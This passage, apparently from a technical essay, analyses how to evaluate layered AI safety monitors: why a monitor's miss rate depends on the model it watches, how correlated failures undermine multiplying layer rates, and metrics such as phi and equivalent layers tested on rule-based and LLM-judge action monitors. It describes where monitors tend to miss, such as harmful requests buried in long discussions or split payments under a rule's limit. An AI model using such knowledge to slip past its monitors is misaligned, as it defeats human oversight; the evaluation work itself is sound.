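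A test of the in-stack miss rate uses only the cases where the model fails. At a model failure rate of 2%, 1,000 requests yield about 20 such cases. Suppose the monitor catches all 20. If its true miss rate were *s*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *s*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 14%. So the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the monitor misses less than about 14% of failures. To show that it misses less than 1%, the test needs 299 failures without a miss, or about 15,000 requests. If the monitor misses one, the test needs 473 failures.

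| Model failure rate | Failures expected in 1,000 requests | Upper limit on the miss rate if the monitor catches them all | Requests needed to show a miss rate below 1%, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 20% | 200 | 1.5% | about 1,500 |
| 2% | 20 | 14% | about 15,000 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 78% | about 150,000 |

OpenAI's refusal scores on cyber jailbreaks give a rough idea of how many requests it takes to test a monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't refuse 41% of the requests, so if each of those responses counts as a failure, about 730 requests would produce the 299 failures. GPT-6 Astra is more cautious and didn't refuse 8.5%, so the same test would take about 3,500 requests, almost five times as many.

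As long as the model fails on only 2% of requests, this uncertainty about the monitor matters little, because even a monitor that misses 14% of failures would miss failures on only about 0.3% of all requests. If the model failed on 50% of requests, the same monitor would miss failures on 7% of all requests.

### Whether the layers' results improve the estimate of the leak rate

An evaluator needs each layer's results to work out what each layer contributes. It is less clear whether those results also give a better estimate of the leak rate. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) examines this question for a protection system with two software channels, either of which can shut down a dangerous plant. It compares an assessor who sees only whether the whole system failed (the black-box view) with one who sees how each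 channel responded (the clear-box view).

The assessor uses Bayesian inference, starting with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about the failure rates before the test. Bayes's theorem combines the prior with the test results to give a revised distribution. The black-box assessor needs a prior for one number, the system's failure rate. The clear-box assessor needs a joint prior for three: the failure rate of each channel and the rate at which both fail together.

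Whether the channels' results help in estimating the system's failure rate depends on the choice of prior. Statisticians often use a Dirichlet distribution for problems of this kind because it makes the calculations easy. Littlewood and colleagues found that with this prior the channels' results add nothing to the estimate, so both assessors reach the same one whatever the individual channels did. A Dirichlet prior has this effect because it treats the proportion of joint failures as unrelated to how the remaining cases divide among the other three cells.

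In another set of calculations, they supposed that the assessor already knew the channels' failure rates exactly, at 10 per 10,000 demands for channel A and 5 per 10,000 for channel B. (A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs to be shut down.) The only uncertainty was how often both channels would fail on the same demand. Under one of their priors, every rate of joint failure from 0 to 5 per 10,000 was equally likely, which gives a median of 2.5. The table shows the medians after various results from 10,000 test demands.

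| Result of the test | Median joint failure rate per 10,000, black-box view | Median joint failure rate per 10,000, clear-box view |
|---|---|---|
| A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times, never together | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times, 3 of them together | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times, all 5 together | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Neither channel fails | 0.7 | 4.2 |

When the channels fail but never together, the clear-box assessor can be slightly more optimistic than the black-box assessor. When all of B's failures coincide with failures of A, the black-box estimate of the failure probability is too low. System-level results alone can therefore make a system look better or worse than the full evidence warrants, although Littlewood and colleagues say the extra information helps only a little in this example.

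In the last row, a flawless test raises the clear-box estimate from 2.5 to 4.2. This odd result comes from assuming that the channels' failure rates are known exactly. If A fails on an average of 10 demands in 10,000 and B on 5, then an average of 15 demands involve a failure when the two never overlap, but only 10 when they overlap completely. A test with no failures is very unlikely either way, but about 150 times as likely with complete overlap as with none, so the assessor has to treat it as strong evidence of overlap. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that this simplified prior is useful only if the test is long enough for some channel failures to appear. An evaluator who treated a model's and a monitor's solo failure rates as exact would have the same problem with a short joint test.

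Littlewood and Povyakalo later proposed a prior that is easier to state. The assessor gives a single probability that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the channels are no worse than independent. Before any test, the cautious estimate of the system's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, because the assessor has to allow for a 10% chance that the channels always fail together. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the estimate falls to about 2 in 100,000. Because of the remaining doubt, this is still about 20 times the rate for independent channels, which would fail together once in a million demands.

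The number of tests the assessor needs also depends heavily on this doubt. Littlewood and Povyakalo considered a system with two channels, one that fails once in 10,000 demands and one that fails once in 1,000. They calculated that supporting a claim that the system fails no more than once in a million demands would take 43,667 failure-free demands if the assessor had 10% doubt, but 1,055 with 1% doubt. An assessor who is more confident about coupling can therefore avoid most of the testing, so it is important to ask what that confidence is based on.

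### When nobody is sure which cases were harmful

All of this assumes that each response has been correctly labelled as harmful or harmless, but the person or model doing the labelling can make mistakes. Suppose the model fails on 20 of 1,000 requests and the monitor catches all 20. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the other 980 responses as harmful, it adds about 10 false failures, which the monitor correctly lets through. The monitor then appears to have missed about 10 of 30 failures, when it actually missed none.

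The same judge would add about 8 false failures to system A and 10 to B, but none to C, whose model never refuses. A's monitor would seem to miss 13% of failures instead of 10%, but an evaluator could still tell the three systems apart. Labelling errors distort the results most when the model is good, because there are then few real failures.

Doctors have the same difficulty when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that also makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, explain that if the older test sometimes raises false alarms and nobody allows for this, the new test will appear to miss more cases than it does. They asked whether one could estimate both tests' error rates without knowing who was ill.

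When nobody knows which patients are ill, the results of two tests on one group of patients aren't enough to work out the tests' error rates. The results sort the patients into four categories (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement), which gives three independent proportions. There are five unknowns: the share of patients who are ill, and a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for each test. A second group of patients brings the number of proportions to six. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, the share of its patients who are ill. All six unknowns can then be worked out, provided that the illness is more common in one group and the tests make their errors independently.

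Hui and Walter tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. This outside check matters because a model with as many unknowns as proportions will normally fit the data whether or not its assumptions are true. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs were skin tests.

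An AI operator could try the same thing by running two harm detectors on ordinary traffic and on requests from professional testers. But it would be hard to defend the assumption that each detector has the same error rates on both, because the testers write their requests to fool detectors.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption with additional data. The study uses two imperfect detectors to estimate how much of the web contains AI-generated text. It estimates false alarms from pages collected before 2022, when such text was rare, and misses from labelled benchmarks. It also lets the error rates vary between types of page. The main analysis excludes another detector because its errors were too closely tied to those of one already in use. An operator could copy this design by including some requests it knows are harmless and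 some it knows are harmful.

A few conclusions need no such assumptions. If two judges disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm that can prove, without any correct labels, that at least one judge in a group falls short of a required accuracy. For example, if two judges disagree on 44 of 1,000 responses, one of them must have made at least 22 mistakes. The alarm never goes off wrongly, but it can't detect mistakes that all the judges share.

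### Estimating the cases that every detector missed

Shared mistakes are a practical problem because an operator's staff can't read everything. They typically check only the cases that a detector has flagged, so no one reviews the harmful cases that every detector missed. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes a similar practice in medicine, where doctors usually order a confirmatory test only for patients with at least one positive result.

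Capture-recapture is a way of estimating how many there are. Biologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count deaths that are missing from official lists. Suppose two detectors flag 80 and 60 cases, with 48 in common, and staff confirm that all of them are harmful. The second detector found 48 of the first detector's 80 cases, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all harmful cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 100. The general formula, which *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies to two incomplete lists of deaths, is

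total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both lists.

Here it gives 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. The two detectors together found 92 different cases, so both missed 8.

This assumes that the second detector is as good at finding cases the first one missed as cases the first one caught. Positive coupling breaks that assumption, because each detector is more likely to miss a case that the other missed. The second detector found 12 cases that the first one missed. If those 12 were only 40% of the first detector's misses, 18 cases got past both detectors. If they were 20%, 48 did. All of these possibilities fit the two lists equally well.

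More data of the same kind won't settle the matter. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that different assumptions can fit the observed data identically yet give arbitrarily different totals, and recommends giving no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption. A third detector helps an evaluator judge whether the other two are coupled. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of the method's use in public health, strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason. But the evaluator then has to assume something about how all three are related.

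Experience with software suggests that capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method's assumptions don't fully hold when people inspect software for faults, and that it underestimates how many faults remain. Something similar happened with AI reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), where the researchers had a list of 150 known errors. Reviews by two different models found 85 of these errors in total, including 35 that both found. Independent reviewers with the same individual success rates would have found more together. With these counts, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of at most 103, however the other 50 finds are split between the two reviewers. Someone using the formula without the list would have concluded that at most 18 errors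 remained, when there were 65.

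## Why a monitor's miss rate depends on the model it watches

A model and its monitor can miss the same harmful requests because some are hard for either to spot. If a user hides a harmful request in a long technical discussion, the model may be more likely to comply and the monitor more likely to let the answer through. The monitor then does worst on the cases where the operator most needs it. Its in-stack miss rate depends on which cases the model fails on, so retraining the model can change that rate even if the monitor stays the same.

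### Difficulty and covariance

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on case *x*. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so this probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the monitor misses the failure if it happens. The probability of a leak on case *x* is then *f*(*x*) × *m*(*x*), and the leak rate is the average of this product over all cases:

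leak rate = average of *f*(*x*)*m*(*x*) = (average of *f*) × (average of *m*) + covariance of *f* and *m*.

The covariance is the average of (*f*(*x*) − average of *f*) × (*m*(*x*) − average of *m*). It is positive if cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the monitor too, and negative if they tend to be easy for the monitor. Multiplying the two averages gives the right leak rate only if the covariance is zero.

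The average of *f* is the model failure rate. The average of *m* is the solo miss rate that an evaluator would measure by giving the monitor one of this model's harmful responses to every case. Dividing the equation by the model failure rate gives

in-stack miss rate = solo miss rate + covariance / model failure rate.

Eckhardt and Lee introduced the idea that inputs vary in difficulty in 1985 to explain why programs written by separate teams may not fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if one program fails on a randomly chosen input, that input is more likely to be difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail as well. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same development process, so the same inputs are difficult for both. The covariance between their failures then equals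 the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative, so on average a pair of programs never does better than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that teams deliberately develop by different methods. Each method can have its own difficult inputs, so the covariance can be negative, in which case the pair does better than independent programs.

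### Training away the easy failures

Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and 10% are hard. The model fails on 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. The monitor misses 5% of failures on easy cases and 55% of failures on hard ones. Each layer's solo rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

If the layers failed independently, the leak rate would be 1%. It is actually

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%,

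and the in-stack miss rate is 32.5%. Out of 10,000 cases, the model fails on 450 easy ones and 550 hard ones. Only a tenth of the cases are hard, but they produce more than half of the failures that the monitor has to catch.

Suppose the developer trains the model until it never fails on easy cases. The model failure rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, but the leak rate barely changes, because the monitor was already catching nearly all the failures on easy cases. The developer could instead have removed the same number of failures from the hard cases by cutting the model's failure rate there from 55% to 10%.

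| Model | Model failure rate | In-stack miss rate | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 32.5% | 3.25% |
| Trained on the easy cases | 5.5% | 55% | 3.03% |
| Trained on the hard cases | 5.5% | 14% | 0.78% |

The two trained models perform equally well when tested alone, but the first leaks almost four times as often as the second behind the same monitor. An operator who assumed that the monitor would still miss 32.5% of failures would predict a leak rate of 1.8% for both.

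The miss rate rose from 32.5% to 55% even though the monitor is unchanged, because the failures it used to catch no longer happen. Someone who tracks only the miss rate could wrongly conclude that the monitor has deteriorated.

The effect can also help the operator. If the monitor's hard cases are a different tenth of the inputs from the model's, both solo rates are still 10%, but the leak rate is only 0.75% and the in-stack miss rate is 7.5%. So when choosing between two monitors with the same solo miss rate, the operator should prefer the one whose weaknesses overlap less with the model's.

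### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The theory grew out of a practical question about N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems commonly assumed the versions would fail independently.

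Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave all 27 the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had checked extensively.

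The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the result far exceeded that threshold, at about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts.

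The failure counts for individual pairs of programs show how much a program's value as a backup depends on its partner. Version 12 failed on only 0.04% of all inputs, but those included all 71 inputs on which version 7 failed. Version 3 failed on 2,297 inputs. Version 20 also failed on 14% of those, and version 22 on only 2%. In a system that needed only one correct answer, version 22 would therefore have been the better backup for version 3, even though it failed ten times as often overall as version 20.

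Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the other did.

### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming did not welcome the result. Most of the criticism came from Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, whom Knight and Leveson quote at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics objected that classroom programmers had worked without a prescribed method and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, there was only one identical pair among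 the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, many coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated. They also noted that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. But they conceded that the UCLA researchers might have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

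Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent, and one of their critics had taken part in it. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would make failures less dependent on each other, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that showed this. Lyu, another of the critics, later ran further experiments with colleagues. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate.

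Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point out that several versions can be much more reliable than one on average, even if nobody can calculate the gain by multiplying their failure rates.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post about the results on the blog The Shape of Code, the agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages. The researchers excluded the programs that failed the acceptance test and ran the rest on a million inputs.

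| Programs | Inputs on which two or more should fail if independent | Inputs on which two or more did fail |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs. But the agents' Pascal and Rust programs failed together about 70 times as often as independence predicts, compared with 10 times for the students' programs, so it would be hard to blame the original result on the students' inexperience.

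Multiplying two layers' failure rates to get their joint failure rate assumes that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption for systems that must be extremely reliable. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 cases, independence implies that they fail together once in a million. Checking that takes millions of cases, and an evaluator who could run that many could measure the leak rate directly.

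### A checker and the component it checks

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that the reliability of a component with a checker is just as hard to predict from separate tests as that of an N-version system. Engineers have long trusted simple error checkers, even while they argued about N-version programming, because a checker doesn't repeat the component's work and so seemed likely to make different mistakes. One might expect the same of a monitor, which doesn't repeat the model's work.

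Their example is a program that calculates the sine of a number *x*, with an error of up to 5% allowed. The checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1, which is impossible for a sine, or noticeably greater than *x*, which is impossible for the inputs in question. If *x* is 1, the correct result is about 0.84, so 1.2 and 0.6 are both failures, but only 1.2 sets off the alarm. Two programs could therefore fail on exactly the same inputs while the checker catches every failure of one and none of the other.

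In the example with easy and hard cases, *m*(*x*) was fixed for each kind of case, and training changed only how often the model failed. In Popov and Strigini's example, *m*(*x*) itself changes with the program, because the checker reacts to the wrong answer as well as to the question. Similarly, two chatbots might comply with the same request for malware, but one might reproduce a well-known virus that the monitor recognises, while the other writes new code that it misses.

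Their model makes this explicit by adding the output *y*. In the terms used here,

leak rate = sum over all *x* and *y* of *Q*(*x*) × *L*(*x*, *y*) × *w*(*x*, *y*),

where *Q*(*x*) is the share of cases that are of type *x*, *L*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*, and *w*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if *y* is harmful and the monitor misses it, and 0 otherwise. Only *w* belongs to the monitor. The users determine *Q*, and the model determines *L*. Popov and Strigini conclude that a checker's coverage, the share of failures it catches, is a property of the checker and the primary component together. Measuring it for the checker alone is, in their view, "suspect or meaningless".

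For the same reason, the common shortcut of averaging a monitor's miss rates across categories of request, weighted by how often users send each category, gives the wrong overall miss rate. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 5% of failures on easy cases and 55% on hard ones, and weighting these rates by the share of cases gives 10%. But only 45% of the model's failures were on easy cases, and weighting by the share of failures gives the correct rate of 32.5%. The shortcut can also overestimate the miss rate, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

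Improving the primary component doesn't always improve the system. A developer may fix a fault whose effects the checker always caught and introduce a rarer one that it always misses. Popov and Strigini say that a change is guaranteed to help only if the component becomes correct on some inputs and doesn't start to fail on any others. Strictly speaking, its remaining wrong answers must also stay the same, because a changed wrong answer could get past the checker. Retraining an AI model is unlikely to meet these conditions, because it usually changes the model's behaviour on many kinds of request.

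### What seeded faults can measure

A good component rarely fails, so a tester who wants to measure a checker's coverage may have to create failures. Engineers seed faults, for example by changing a few lines of a program, and count how many of the resulting failures the checker catches. Evaluators do something similar when they instruct a model to write harmful responses for the monitor to catch.

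Popov and Strigini think this works well in some settings. Cosmic rays occasionally corrupt a computer's memory, and a tester can speed up the process by exposing the computer to stronger radiation. If that radiation has the same mix of particles as the natural kind and hits the same places, it produces the same kinds of faults, only more often. The coverage measured in the test should then also hold in normal use. The measurement could still be wrong if a second fault arrives before the computer has recovered from the first, but the tester can measure how often that happens.

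Faults in software design are different, because nobody knows whether the seeded ones resemble those the developers left in the program. The checker might catch 95% of the seeded faults and hardly any of the real ones. In principle, the true coverage could be anything from 0 to 100%. Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely, but they object that researchers rarely explain how far off their published coverage figures might be in other conditions.

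Popov and Strigini also object to using these figures to rank products, which many researchers still do even though they accept that the absolute values are unreliable. Each product has its own real faults, which may be more or less like the seeded ones, so the best product could come last in the test. Popov and Strigini still think seeded faults are useful for finding and repairing weaknesses in a checker. Testers can also use them to set a minimum standard, since a product that can't cope with common, well-known faults is probably inadequate. They ask researchers to justify forecasts of coverage with an argument specific to the system, and to compare earlier forecasts with what happened in operation.

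### A simulated car and its safety monitor

Popov and Strigini showed that improving a component could make the whole system less safe, but gave no measurements. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove the car and learned by trial and error. The safety monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and braked if the car came too close to one for its current speed.

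The researchers saved the neural network at five stages of its training (C1 to C5) and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 routes at four traffic levels, with four random variations of each combination. They first recorded the network driving each trip without the monitor. Then they replayed the trip with the monitor running, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented. It also meant the monitor could never cause a crash, as a real one might by braking suddenly in front of another car.

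Training reduced the network's crash rate, though not steadily. In normal traffic the network crashed 0.95 times per kilometre at stage C1, 0.50 times at C2 and 0.29 times at C5. Between C1 and C2 the monitor's miss rate stayed at 24%, so the vehicle as a whole also crashed about half as often. But by C5 the monitor was missing 43% of the crashes that the network would have caused.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Share of crashes the monitor missed, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
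|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 drove more safely than C2 without the monitor but crashed more often with it. With twice the usual number of vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help. In the dangerous situations that remained, the monitor was less often able to prevent a crash.

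They also calculated what an engineer would have predicted by combining C5's crash rate with the miss rate measured for C2. The prediction was 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

The increase in the miss rate is the better supported of the two results. Each level of traffic had 600 trips with at most one crash each, so the 4% difference between C2 and C5 in normal traffic could easily be chance. The jump in the miss rate from 24% to 43% is much too large to be chance. C2 and C5 were also not consecutive stages, and the network became a worse driver between them before it improved. There was only one pair of consecutive stages where the network improved while the vehicle became less safe, C3 to C4 with twice the pedestrians, and the changes there were small.

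Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, so anyone arguing that a car is safe can't simply assume that it won't. They don't claim that it is common in real cars. Their simulated car was very unsafe, and they trained it only once. They conclude that engineers need to assess the whole vehicle again after every change to the neural network. That is much more work than testing the network and the monitor separately, which many engineers had hoped would be enough.

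### When multiplying is justified

An assessor may multiply probabilities in one important case. Littlewood and Rushby's work on it arose from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors accepted that it might fail up to once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

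Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that no demand, however unusual, will ever make it fail dangerously because of a design fault. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Then

probability that both fail ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which the simple channel fails whenever the complex channel does. Whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a failure of the complex channel on a particular demand is no evidence of a fault in the simple channel. The probability that the complex channel fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple channel has a fault. In terms of the earlier formula,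 *m*(*x*) is either 0 for every case or 1 for every case, so it doesn't vary with difficulty and the covariance is zero.

If the assessors of Sizewell B had put the chance of a design fault in the secondary system at, say, 1%, the bound would be one failure in 100,000 demands. But both systems might rest on the same misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. An assessor who sees the complex primary system fail in testing may begin to suspect this and lose confidence in the simple secondary system too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for causes common to both systems. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which would bring the total in this example to 2 in 100,000.

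The argument holds only if each channel can make the system safe on its own and the two share as little machinery as possible. It also requires strong evidence that the simple channel is perfect, such as a precise specification of what counts as a dangerous failure, a proof that the design meets it, and tests without a single failure. If a test reveals a failure, the channel can no longer be claimed to be perfect and has to be replaced.

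A learned monitor quickly fails the last premise. The input filter Jev missed 22 of 720 harmful requests, so it is certainly imperfect and *p*B is 1. The bound is then the model's own failure rate, which gives the filter no credit. Nor could anyone prove a classifier correct, because there is no precise specification of a harmful answer. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a monitor that misses several percent of ordinary test cases is far from quasi-perfect too.

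Avoiding machine learning isn't enough either, as the laser-based monitor in the driving simulation showed. A better candidate is a very simple rule against a narrowly defined harm, such as a few lines of code that stop an AI agent from making any payment over $1,000. A programmer could plausibly prove that this code blocks every such payment. But Littlewood and Rushby distinguish a perfect channel from one that meets its specification, because the specification may be wrong. For example, the operator may really want to stop the agent from emptying an account, which it could still do with a series of $900 payments.

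## How coupling between AI safeguards is measured

Nobody can prove a language model correct, so an operator who uses one to back up another layer has to measure how often the two fail together. The direct way is to run both on the same harmful cases and count the joint misses, the cases that both let through. Researchers have several ways to turn that count into a measure of coupling, and some of these measures can make two layers that overlap completely look almost independent.

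In the example with easy and hard cases, each layer missed 10% of the cases, and both layers missed the same 3.25%. If their misses were independent, that overlap would be 1%.

### The correlation φ and its ceiling

The most common measure is φ (phi), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of zeros and ones, with a one for every case that a layer misses. If the layers miss shares *p* and *q* of the cases, then

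φ = (joint miss rate − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

It is 0 if the layers miss together as often as they would by chance, and negative if less often. In the example it is (0.0325 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.25.

Even a φ this low can make joint misses much more common than independence predicts when each layer rarely misses. In the example, joint misses are 3.25 times as common as predicted. If each layer missed only 1% of cases, the same φ would make them about 26 times as common. If each missed half, they would be only 1.25 times as common.

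As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, φ also can't reach 1 unless both layers have the same miss rate. If *p* is the smaller rate, the ceiling is

√(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))).

Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses 50%, including every case that the first misses. The second layer adds nothing, yet φ is only 0.10, the highest value these miss rates allow. Anyone comparing pairs of layers with different miss rates should therefore divide each pair's φ by its maximum possible value.

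### The beta factor and the failure ratio

Reliability engineers usually measure coupling with the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. For two layers with equal miss rates, an engineer can estimate beta by assuming that misses outside the common cause are independent. In the example, each layer misses 10% of cases. The fitted common cause defeats both layers on 2.7% of cases, and each layer separately misses 7.5% of the rest. Beta is the common cause's share of each layer's miss rate, 2.7/10, or 0.27.

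But the example contains no such cause. Both layers do badly on the same tenth of the cases. The calculation gives 0.27 with or without a shared cause, so a beta factor estimated from joint misses is no evidence that the layers share a broken part.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a simpler measure for a model that writes code and another that checks it: the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected if the two models failed independently. In the example, this ratio is 3.25. An evaluator can also calculate it by dividing the checker's miss rate on the coding model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. This second method works only if the independent flaws are otherwise similar to the coding model's, which has long been hard to ensure with seeded faults.

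### Equivalent layers

Yang suggests asking how many independent layers would leak as little as the ones in the stack. If *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), the number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*).

In the example, *n* is ln(0.0325)/ln(0.1), or about 1.49, so the two layers are worth about one and a half independent ones.

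The joint miss rate can't exceed the lowest individual miss rate, so *n* can't fall below the logarithm of that lowest rate divided by ln(*g*). This floor is 1 when the individual rates are equal and rises as they move apart. Yang therefore also reports where *n* lies between its floor and the actual number of layers, on a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence.

| Miss rates of the two layers | Joint misses | φ | Equivalent layers | Floor | Position between overlap (0) and independence (1) |
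|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 3.25% | 0.25 | 1.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.26% | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1% and 50% | 1% | 0.10 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0 |
| 60% and 60% | 36% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The pair in the third row looks nearly independent by φ or *n* alone, but its second layer catches nothing that the first misses. The last pair is fully independent but still lets through more than a third of the harmful cases. *n* doesn't reflect this because it measures only overlap, not how good the layers are.

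### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang applied these measures to layers that check an AI agent's next action, such as running a command, and decide whether to allow it. One layer consisted of 174 rules that search the action's text for suspicious patterns. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that Yang prompted to assess the action: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

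Every layer assessed the same 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which it should have blocked. Yang hid the human-written descriptions from the judges because the descriptions of 126 of the 560 harmful actions contained a word that gave the answer away. The actions were written for the test, so the study measures coupling between monitors, not between a monitor and the model it watches.

The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Haiku also missed 10.5%, but Haiku and Opus together missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%.

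A layer could also answer "review", which would send the action to a human. Yang calculated everything twice, first counting these answers as catches and then as misses.

| Pair | Equivalent layers if review is a catch | Equivalent layers if review is a miss | Median φ (catch, miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 0.34, 0.43 |
| Rules and one judge (4 pairs) | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 0.00, 0.01 |

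All six pairs of judges had significantly correlated misses, but none of the four pairs of a judge and the rules did. Unequal miss rates don't explain this difference. When review counts as a miss, the floors were at most 1.17 for the pairs of judges and 1.09 for the pairs that included the rules.

Haiku alone missed 59 harmful actions. Adding Opus as a second judge cut that to 29, about half, even though the pair counted as only 1.32 equivalent layers. Adding the rules instead of Opus cut it to 9.

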